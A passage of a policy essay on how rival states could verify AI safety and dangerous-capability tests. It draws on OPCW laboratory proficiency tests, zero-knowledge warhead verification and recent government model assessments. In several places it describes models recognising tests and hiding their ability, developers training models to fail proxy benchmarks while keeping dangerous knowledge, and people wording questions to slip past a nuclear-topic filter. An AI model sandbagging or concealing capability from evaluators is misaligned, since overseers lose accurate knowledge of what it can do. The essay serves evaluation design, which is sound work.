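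3. The OPCW's staff replace the participants' names with code numbers. Participants write in English on standard forms, so that the grader cannot easily guess who they are.
4. A laboratory that is not competing grades the reports. It has to analyse the samples itself.
5. The participants see the preliminary results and can comment before the OPCW makes them final. In recent tests they have had two weeks to do so.

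Preparing the samples takes a lot of work. Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* describes how Britain's defence laboratory spent months preparing for the 56th test and built scenarios that imitated a real investigation.

A laboratory gets an A for identifying every spiking chemical with sufficient data and a B for missing one. It gets a C if it identifies more than it misses, and a D if it identifies fewer than half. Reporting a chemical that was not there earns an F. The OPCW gave an F to a Brazilian navy laboratory in the 50th test, although the laboratory had correctly identified four chemicals with sufficient data (OPCW, 2022). The severity makes sense because in a real case a false positive could lead to a false accusation of using chemical weapons.

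A laboratory needs three As, or two As and a B, in its last three tests to be designated, which makes it eligible for real samples. It must normally take part every year to stay designated. If it does badly, the OPCW can suspend or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples. The laboratory must also explain its mistakes and how it corrected them before it can enter another test. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 designated laboratories, four of them suspended, in 24 countries. The suspended laboratories are probably the four with a C or D in recent tests, one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania.

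Rival states have accepted each other's laboratories as graders. A Chinese military laboratory graded the 48th test, and OPCW (2021) records that America's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory got an A. OPCW (2025) scheduled another Chinese laboratory to grade the 59th test in 2026 and Livermore to grade the 60th. In the 58th test, OPCW (2026) gave As to 12 of the 25 regular participants, including laboratories from the United States, China, Russia and Iran.

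Grading an analysis of a prepared sample is easier than grading an AI safety test, partly because the laboratory that prepared the sample knows what it added, so there is a right answer that does not depend on anyone's values. Code numbers also hide a participant's identity well among 25 others, but they would hide little if the grader had only an American and a Chinese model to tell apart. The custodian of an AI test could make the models harder to identify by mixing in answers from several models with public weights.

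### What chemists can safely reveal afterwards

After each test, the OPCW discloses which chemicals it used, and it reuses some of them in later tests. Thiodiglycol, for example, appeared in both the 56th and 58th tests. *A review of spiking chemicals* (Norman and Johnson, 2017) lists the chemicals in the first 40 tests to show laboratories the range they should prepare for.

This does little harm, because a laboratory that knows the likely chemicals still needs the skill to find them. In the 58th test, a Hungarian army laboratory named all seven chemicals but did not provide sufficient data for any of them, and got a D. Laboratories must provide proof with each answer. An AI model's refusal comes with no such proof, so knowing the prompts in advance helps a developer much more.

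The OPCW also has rules for faulty samples. In the sixth test, a chemical that should have been added to the samples was missing, and the OPCW gave As to two laboratories that had found a breakdown product of that chemical (OPCW, 2000). The 1997 criteria already allowed this, so the two laboratories did not depend on a grader's goodwill to correct the error.

Two states could adapt the method to check their AI testers before either state tests the other's models. A custodian would take models with public weights, train hidden faults into some of them, and send the whole set to both states' institutes. An institute that found the planted faults would show that it could detect faults of that kind. One that reported a fault in an unaltered model would fail, just as a laboratory fails for a false positive.

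The custodian should not say which models are unaltered. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, a report from Livermore, notes that the OPCW's test samples arrived marked as sample or blank, while real samples arrive as three unidentified containers. Planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise naturally in training, so a good result would not prove that an institute could find natural ones.

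### Joint tests by the AI institutes

Government AI institutes began testing models together in 2024, through a group then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first exercise. Teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore each tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model with public weights, on public benchmarks. They wanted to learn how to work together and did not expect new findings about the model.

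| Team | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, final result | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On GSM8K, the arithmetic test, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and let it reason before answering. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, yet their scores differed by 6.5 percentage points. When the teams shared their code and records, they traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer and how much the model could write before the software cut it off. After the correction, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points, or about 83 of the test's 1,319 questions.

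That error was nearly as large as the worst drop on GSM1k, which was 8 points. Rivals who refused to share code could easily have taken it for contamination or cheating.

The teams' scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading comprehension test that includes questions the text does not answer, differed because the teams instructed the model differently. The British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions, while the Americans had it reason first and spent longer refining their instructions. The American score was 9.4 points higher than the British one. Neither approach is wrong, but two states would have to agree how hard a tester should try to bring out a model's ability before they could compare results. The institutes discussed registering their methods in advance for this reason.

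Later exercises dealt more directly with safety. The second examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, in July 2025, tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (the same department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). Britain, Japan and Singapore led both. The published lists of participants do not mention the United States, although it belongs to the network.

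In December 2025 the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

### A panel for two rival states

Friendly institutes can fix a disagreement by opening their files to each other. Rivals would need a procedure that works without that openness. A panel could run as follows:

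1. The states publish the categories of harm, the scoring rules and the settings for the test. Their teams then practise on a public model until they get the same scores.
2. Each state secretly writes half of the probes and gives them to the custodian.
3. The custodian screens both halves against the published design and rejects probes that are faulty or copied from known tests. It then publishes a commitment to each remaining probe and its marking notes, so that nobody can change them later.
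4. The custodian draws the same number of probes from each half, using a joint random seed, and puts them to both states' models in enclaves.
5. It scores the two halves separately, and each state can dispute the results.

Separate scores matter because a state's own developers may have seen the half that it wrote. In this invented example, each half has 300 probes:

| | Probes written by State A | Probes written by State B |
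|---|---|---|
| State A's model passes | 97% | 82% |
| State B's model passes | 88% | 85% |

State A's model averages 89.5% and would pass a test with a pass mark of 85%, but it would fail on the half that State A did not write. State B should therefore judge State A's model only on State B's probes, and vice versa.

The other scores can still reveal a problem. State A's model does 15 points better on State A's probes than on the rest, while State B's model does only 3 points better on those same probes. The 12-point difference measures the two models' combined advantage on their own sides' probes. If the results are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 3.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

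The figures do not show which side had the advantage. State B's probes may be 15 points harder, in which case State B's model is the one with the suspiciously high score. The custodian could check whether they are harder by running several public models on both halves. Even if one side did have an advantage, the cause might be innocent, since a country's developers and its test writers probably worry about the same harms and work in the same language.

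Testing State A's own model on the probes State A wrote also gives some protection against unreasonable questions. If the probes are impossible, that model will fail them too, unless State A has told its developers the answers.

### Disputes and appeals

After the test, each state should receive the probes its model failed, with the model's answers and the reasons for each mark. The OPCW's practice suggests that states should have a short deadline for objections and should not be able to submit new answers afterwards.

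Opening a probe reveals nothing new to the model's owner if the model ran on the owner's computers, because the owner has already seen it. After a test in an enclave, the custodian cannot reuse a probe once it has been opened. A state might dispute every failure just to read the probes. The panel could limit each state to ten disputes per test, counting only those it loses.

A few faulty probes can change a verdict. Suppose the pass mark is 90% and a model passes 264 of 300 probes, or 88%. If the panel cancels seven of the probes it failed, the model has passed 264 of 293, or 90.1%. But a state will dispute only the faulty probes that its model failed. So the custodian should also review a random sample of passes, and cancel any faulty probe for both models.

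If one judge from each state and one neutral judge settled disputes, the neutral judge would probably decide every serious case, and both governments would know whom to pressure. Each dispute could instead go to three judges drawn by lot from a larger neutral group. If one state controlled two judges in a group of nine, it would have a majority in about 8% of draws of three, compared with about a 22% chance of controlling a single judge drawn from the same group. Judges need to see only the disputed probes, so enlarging the group does not put the rest of the bank at risk.

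### Vetoes and disagreement over what is unsafe

States may ask for a veto over probes they consider unfair. To use it before the test, the tested state would have to read the questions, which would defeat their purpose. If it could veto probes afterwards, it could remove its model's failures. If a model fails 60 of 300 probes and its owner can strike out 30 of those failures without giving a reason, the failure rate falls from 20% to 11%. States should therefore settle their objections to whole categories before anyone writes the probes, and use appeals for faults in individual probes.

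The states would still have to decide which categories to include. One state may count harsh criticism of its government as unsafe, while the other counts a refusal to write it as over-refusal, and no model could satisfy both. The states could attach consequences only to categories they agree on, such as help with biological weapons. Each could test for its other concerns and report the results for information only.

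The core might be narrow, and a state could keep it narrow on purpose to protect a weakness in its own model. A custodian cannot solve this because it has no authority to decide what the agreement covers. Wasil and colleagues leave to future work how an international AI body should make its main decisions, divide power between countries and respond to violations.

### Infiltration and leaks by the authors

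A custodian that holds both halves is an obvious target for both states' intelligence services. One employee with full access who was secretly working for a state could give it every probe its rival had written. Suppose each employee has an independent 2% chance of leaking. If ten people can read everything, the chance of a complete leak is about 18%. If only three people can read each probe, the average share of the bank that leaks is about 6%, however many people the custodian employs. Giving each employee slightly different versions of the probes would also help trace a leak.

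Each state could go further and keep its own half until the test, then send it encrypted to the enclave. The custodian would screen only a random sample, which the state would then retire. If 5% of the probes in the bank are unfair, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This arrangement would make infiltrating the custodian much less useful, but some unfair probes would reach the appeal stage.

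The people who write a state's probes can leak them to either side. If they tell their own country's developers, they spoil a result that the rival should ignore anyway. If the rival recruits one of them, it learns the probes its own model will face. The state that wrote the probes then suffers from its own poor security, so it has a strong reason to protect them. If a third party wrote the whole test bank, a leak would hurt a state that could not have prevented it.

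### Bodies that include both the United States and China

The OPCW shows that laboratories from both countries can take part in one testing system, and even grade each other. However, the main network of government AI testers does not include China. UK AISI (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the network's ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China might therefore hesitate to accept the network, or any of its members, as a neutral custodian.

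Both countries take part in the International Organization for Standardization through their national standards bodies. The organization writes technical standards, including the one the OPCW follows in its proficiency tests, but it does not test AI models. The two governments' planned dialogue on testing methods would require much less trust than a joint custodian with secret probes. The dialogue could still cover the first step of a panel, because two teams can compare their code and scores on a public model without revealing secrets.

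## Showing a rival state tests of dangerous capability

A joint panel requires each state to give its probes to someone else. States may agree to this for probes about fraud or hate speech. They will be far more reluctant to share probes about biological, nuclear and cyber weapons, because a rival can use those probes to do harm even if it never uses them to cheat on the tests.

### What a dangerous probe gives away

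The most obvious risk is that the tests will reveal hazardous knowledge. A question can describe a step towards a weapon, and the answer key is more dangerous because it shows what works. The harm depends on who reads the test. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a question about basic bomb design would teach either government little, but it could help a terrorist group if it leaked further.

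A test also reveals what the verifier knows and fears. If many of its questions concern one obscure technique, a rival may infer that the verifier's scientists have found that the technique works, or that their country has no defence against it. Designers of nuclear inspections face the same problem, because the properties inspectors use to identify a real warhead may be secret, as *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out. Even public information can become sensitive once someone puts it together. According to Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?*, a Princeton undergraduate designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information in 1976, and the US government classified his work.

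The verifier's methods for drawing out a model's full ability, which testers call elicitation, are a separate secret, because a method that improves a model's performance in a cyber test will probably also improve it in a cyberattack. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, saw a small example of elicitation's effect when it tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The model's mathematics scores were 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

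Finally, the result shows which models are useful as weapons. A rival can use a high score to decide which model to steal, or to download if the weights are public. The model's owner also learns, without any effort of its own, that foreign experts consider its model dangerous.

A test can cause some of these losses without the others. A refusal test needs no answer key, because the verifier only checks whether the model helps. The cyber benchmark ExploitBench uses 41 published flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser and gives the model the patch for each one. Sharing the benchmark reveals little hazardous knowledge, but its scores still rank models by how well they attack software.

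### The filter for nuclear questions

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has found a way to share some of its knowledge with an AI company. In April 2024 it began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would give out dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the tests took place in a top secret environment, and that Anthropic believed no frontier model had been tested in one before.

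After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level open to Anthropic's staff. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that checks conversations with Claude.

The two sides then had to test the filter without sharing the NNSA's classified knowledge or the conversations of Anthropic's users. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate new ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA then checked whether the filter had labelled them correctly. The filter caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall.

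These figures imply that roughly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful and only about 80 were harmless. Zero false alarms in 80 prompts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. That rate would produce many false alarms in ordinary use, where almost every conversation is harmless. The filter later flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, recognised them as harmless.

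Anthropic wrote both the filter and the prompts that tested it. That was reasonable between partners, but a rival could limit the test to prompts its filter already caught. The filter got a better check by accident when Anthropic's testers tried harmful prompts without knowing it was running, and it flagged them.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that the filter is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. The student's 1976 design weakens this objection, because a model might also assemble something dangerous from public sources. But the filter's accuracy does not measure how much Claude could reveal without it, and the NNSA has good reason to keep that secret.

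Even within one country, this arrangement depends on politics. In 2026, during a dispute over military use of Claude, President Trump directed the Energy Department to review all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9*.

### American assessments of Chinese models

CAISI also tests Chinese models without their developers' cooperation. CAISI says its official tasks include assessing the capabilities of "adversary AI systems", so its tests also provide intelligence on a competitor.

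In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI described its settings in detail but kept its biology questions and 30 requests for help with cyberattacks private. The biology test measures whether a model answers and how much relevant detail it gives, but not whether the answer is correct, which reduces the need for a hazardous answer key. But a model giving useless instructions can score as badly as one giving working instructions. GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail.

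CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai never received the questions. It tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through online services, whose operators could have logged the questions. CAISI's private questions were therefore better protected from the Chinese developer than from the companies running the American models.

The British and American institutes had less freedom with Moonshot's Kimi K3, which they assessed before the planned public release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says that they ran only selected cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average and finished one attempt in ten. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either task.

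A criminal looking for a free model could learn from published ExploitBench scores that Kimi K3 is a better choice than GLM-5.2. The added harm is probably small, because anyone can run the test on a public model. Publishing ExploitBench scores for a secret military model would reveal much more.

Chinese developers can read anything the US government publishes. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, has urged the US Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major model release. A Chinese translation of its report, 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), says the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a virology test, against a human average of 22.6%. The score identifies a dangerous strength without revealing any of the test questions.

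Some reports have a public part and a secret one. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) published its findings on Chinese models with a separate classified annex, and warned that these models can behave differently in ways ordinary tests may miss. Anthropic did something similar with its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

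| Case | Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear filter | How the partners built it, and its accuracy | The warning signs and the test prompts |
| GLM-5.2 assessment | Scores, settings and descriptions of the tests | The biology and cyber misuse questions |
| Kimi K3 assessment | Cyber scores and the steps reached in the simulated attack | Transcripts of the attempts |
| House report | Findings and recommendations | The classified annex |
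| Anthropic's safeguards report | The argument that its safeguards are adequate | Company secrets and details that could help attackers |

### How to show less, and what it costs

A verifier can replace dangerous questions with proxy questions, which test related but safer knowledge. The best-known early example is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark of 2024, which has more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Its makers left out questions that they considered too sensitive. The benchmark is public, so a developer can train a model to fail its questions but keep the dangerous knowledge they stand in for.

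Proxies are weaker evidence even when nobody cheats. A harmless model may know a lot of ordinary biology, and a dangerous one may lack the particular facts that the proxies cover. In this invented example, the verifier starts from even odds that the model is harmless:

| | Real questions | Proxy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless model scores low | 95% | 70% |
| Dangerous model scores low | 10% | 25% |
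| Likelihood ratio of a low score | 9.5 | 2.8 |
| Confidence that the model is harmless after a low score | 90% | 74% |
| Confidence that the model is harmless after a high score | 5% | 29% |

The verifier can also share results without transcripts. This hides the questions, the answers and most of the elicitation method, but the rival has to trust the scoring. For example, if a rival had seen only how many conversations the UK AI Security Institute's automatic judge flagged for sabotage, it could not have discovered that some were false alarms. Companies' own results can also be hard to check. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because those results depend on Anthropic's internal testing software.

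Access to a test can be tiered. The public might see the method, allied institutes might see some sample questions, and a few cleared officials might see everything. The NNSA's list of warning signs worked this way. Tiers help allies because people they trust can check the full record. A rival state would never reach the top tier, so tiered access is little better for it than a published summary.

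The owner could instead test its model with its own questions while the rival watches. The rival then doesn't have to reveal its questions, but the owner chooses what to ask and may ask it badly on purpose. Scher and Thiergart judge that an owner's unverified report provides very little confidence. They suggest that the verifier could repeat part of the test to see whether it gets the same results. If the owner had falsified 20% of its results, repeating ten at random would miss all the false ones about 11% of the time. Repeating tests would catch invented scores but not a model that deliberately does badly every time. The rival would also learn some of what the owner knows and fears by watching.

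Scher and Thiergart also suggest that the two states could jointly build an AI system to run the tests. It could examine the model much more closely than either state would let a foreign inspector. However, each state would first have to be sure that the other had not hidden instructions in the testing system.

Encrypted execution protects the most with the least loss of evidence, provided both sides trust the chips. According to NIST, CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, the non-profit behind the double-blind test of Google's model. For dangerous capabilities, the enclave would also have to score the answers, because a correct answer may be as hazardous as the answer key. If the enclave released only whether the score was above an agreed limit, the rival would learn little about how useful the model is as a weapon. But the rival also wouldn't know whether the model had passed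 easily or narrowly, and neither side could check for scoring errors.

### Checking a nuclear warhead without seeing inside it

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. They have to confirm that the warheads a state has agreed to dismantle are real, without learning their design. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to do so. A zero-knowledge proof, a term from cryptography, reveals nothing except that the claim is true.

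*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, an earlier paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, explains the idea with marbles. Alice wants to prove that two bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If the two totals match, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob can't work out what that number was.

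For warheads, the inspector needs a reference object that she accepts as genuine, such as a warhead that she picks at random from deployed missiles. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out how an inspection would compare other warheads with it:

1. The two sides agree on the number of neutrons that each detector should record in total. This is the number it would record if nothing stood between it and the neutron source.
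2. The host, which owns the warheads, prepares the detectors in private. It preloads each one with the neutrons that a real warhead would block at that position.
3. The inspector decides at random which set of preloaded detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind each warhead under inspection.
4. The host exposes every object to the same neutron beam, and both sides read the detectors.

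The detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they need no electronics that either side could tamper with.

Suppose the agreed total is 1,000. If a thick part of the warhead lets 300 neutrons through, the host preloads the detector behind it with 700. If a thinner part lets 800 through, the host preloads 200. If the host is honest, every detector ends at about 1,000.

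The random variation reveals nothing about the warhead's design either. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, and the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also Poisson. Every detector's count therefore has a standard deviation of about 32 whatever is inside the warhead, so the inspector could have generated the same numbers without measuring it.

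A dishonest host could prepare detectors to match a fake, but it doesn't know where the inspector will put them. With one reference warhead and one fake, it has an even chance of escaping each round, and about a 3% chance of escaping five. For n objects including the reference,

chance of escape ≤ 1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

where β is the chance that a mismatch goes unnoticed. With ten objects and a β of 10%, this gives 19%, and a second independent round reduces it to about 4%. Cheating also carries another risk, because a mismatch leaves a pattern on the detectors that may reveal secret information about the objects.

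Philippe and colleagues tested the idea on blocks of aluminium and steel. It could confirm a matching arrangement and detect significantly different ones.

In the Sandia National Laboratories *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (2015), Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues reviewed the proposal. They considered the inspector's last-minute choice one of its most important features, but saw no way to do without the reference warhead, because objects that all matched one another might all be empty containers. They also warned that an honest host could leak secrets by accident, because the edges of a slightly misaligned warhead would show up on the detectors.

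The technology is still experimental. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system built from about 500 simple electronic parts, which inspectors could X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of the parts handle the sensitive signal. The system distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, but the researchers have not yet worked out how two states would certify the equipment. They also note that the China Institute of Atomic Energy has studied its own zero-knowledge check. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026.

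### Why AI tests cannot copy the warhead check

An AI test has no reference object to compare models against, because no government can supply a model that both sides know to be safe. States can already use cryptographic fingerprints to prove that two copies of a model are identical, but that shows only that the copies are equally safe or dangerous. They could agree on an old, weak model as a reference and require new models to be no better at dangerous tasks. But a new model would also differ from it in many harmless ways, and a simple comparison could not show which differences matter.

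Without a reference to compare against, inspectors have to check agreed properties. Nuclear experts call this the attribute approach. Glaser and colleagues point out that once the two sides set a threshold, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will go undetected. A limit on an AI model's score in a virology test has the same weakness, since the developer knows how far the score has to fall.

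AI tests also differ from warhead checks in what is kept secret. In a warhead check, the host's object is secret but the inspector's measurement is public, so the host can prepare the detectors in advance. In an AI test, the verifier's questions are secret too. The model's owner would have to see those questions before it could prepare anything to cancel out the model's answers.

A model can recognise a test and hide its ability, unlike a warhead, which can't block fewer neutrons in response to an inspection. This would be a problem even if two states solved every problem of secrecy.

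A verifier could choose late, as a nuclear inspector does when picking a deployed missile, by testing a machine picked at random from those already running a model for ordinary users. If the owner had put a safer model on only one machine in ten, the verifier would have a 90% chance of choosing one of the others. The machine would have to be sealed by the owner at the moment of choice, because the owner can replace software far faster than a warhead.

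### Probes worth giving away

Disclosure can also benefit the state that makes it, because rivals share an interest in keeping weapons from terrorists. Baker and colleagues argue that extreme shared risks can lead even rival powers to cooperate, and cite the responses to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. If American models refuse to help terrorists and Chinese models do not, terrorists will use the Chinese ones. The United States would then benefit from helping Chinese developers make their models refuse too.

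This argument is strongest for refusal tests about biological weapons, because neither government gains when a member of the public gets help with a pathogen. CAISI could give Z.ai some of the questions that GLM-5.2 should have refused, without an answer key. CAISI would reveal some of its concerns by doing this, and would have to keep other questions back for later tests. The benefit would also be limited for a model with public weights, because users who run it themselves can remove its refusals.

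The argument is much weaker for tests of ability in cyberattacks. Both governments may want that ability for themselves, and a task that software can score automatically can also be used as is to train a model. A state that gave its rival such tasks could help it build a better weapon. For tests of nuclear weapons knowledge, the strength of the argument is somewhere in between. Both states already have the weapons and want to keep them from others, but a list of warning signs like the NNSA's would also show people how to word questions to avoid the filter.

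Neither government has announced an exchange of test questions about weapons. In their planned dialogue on testing methods, they could agree on categories of biological misuse and on how to score refusals, then exchange questions that each no longer uses.
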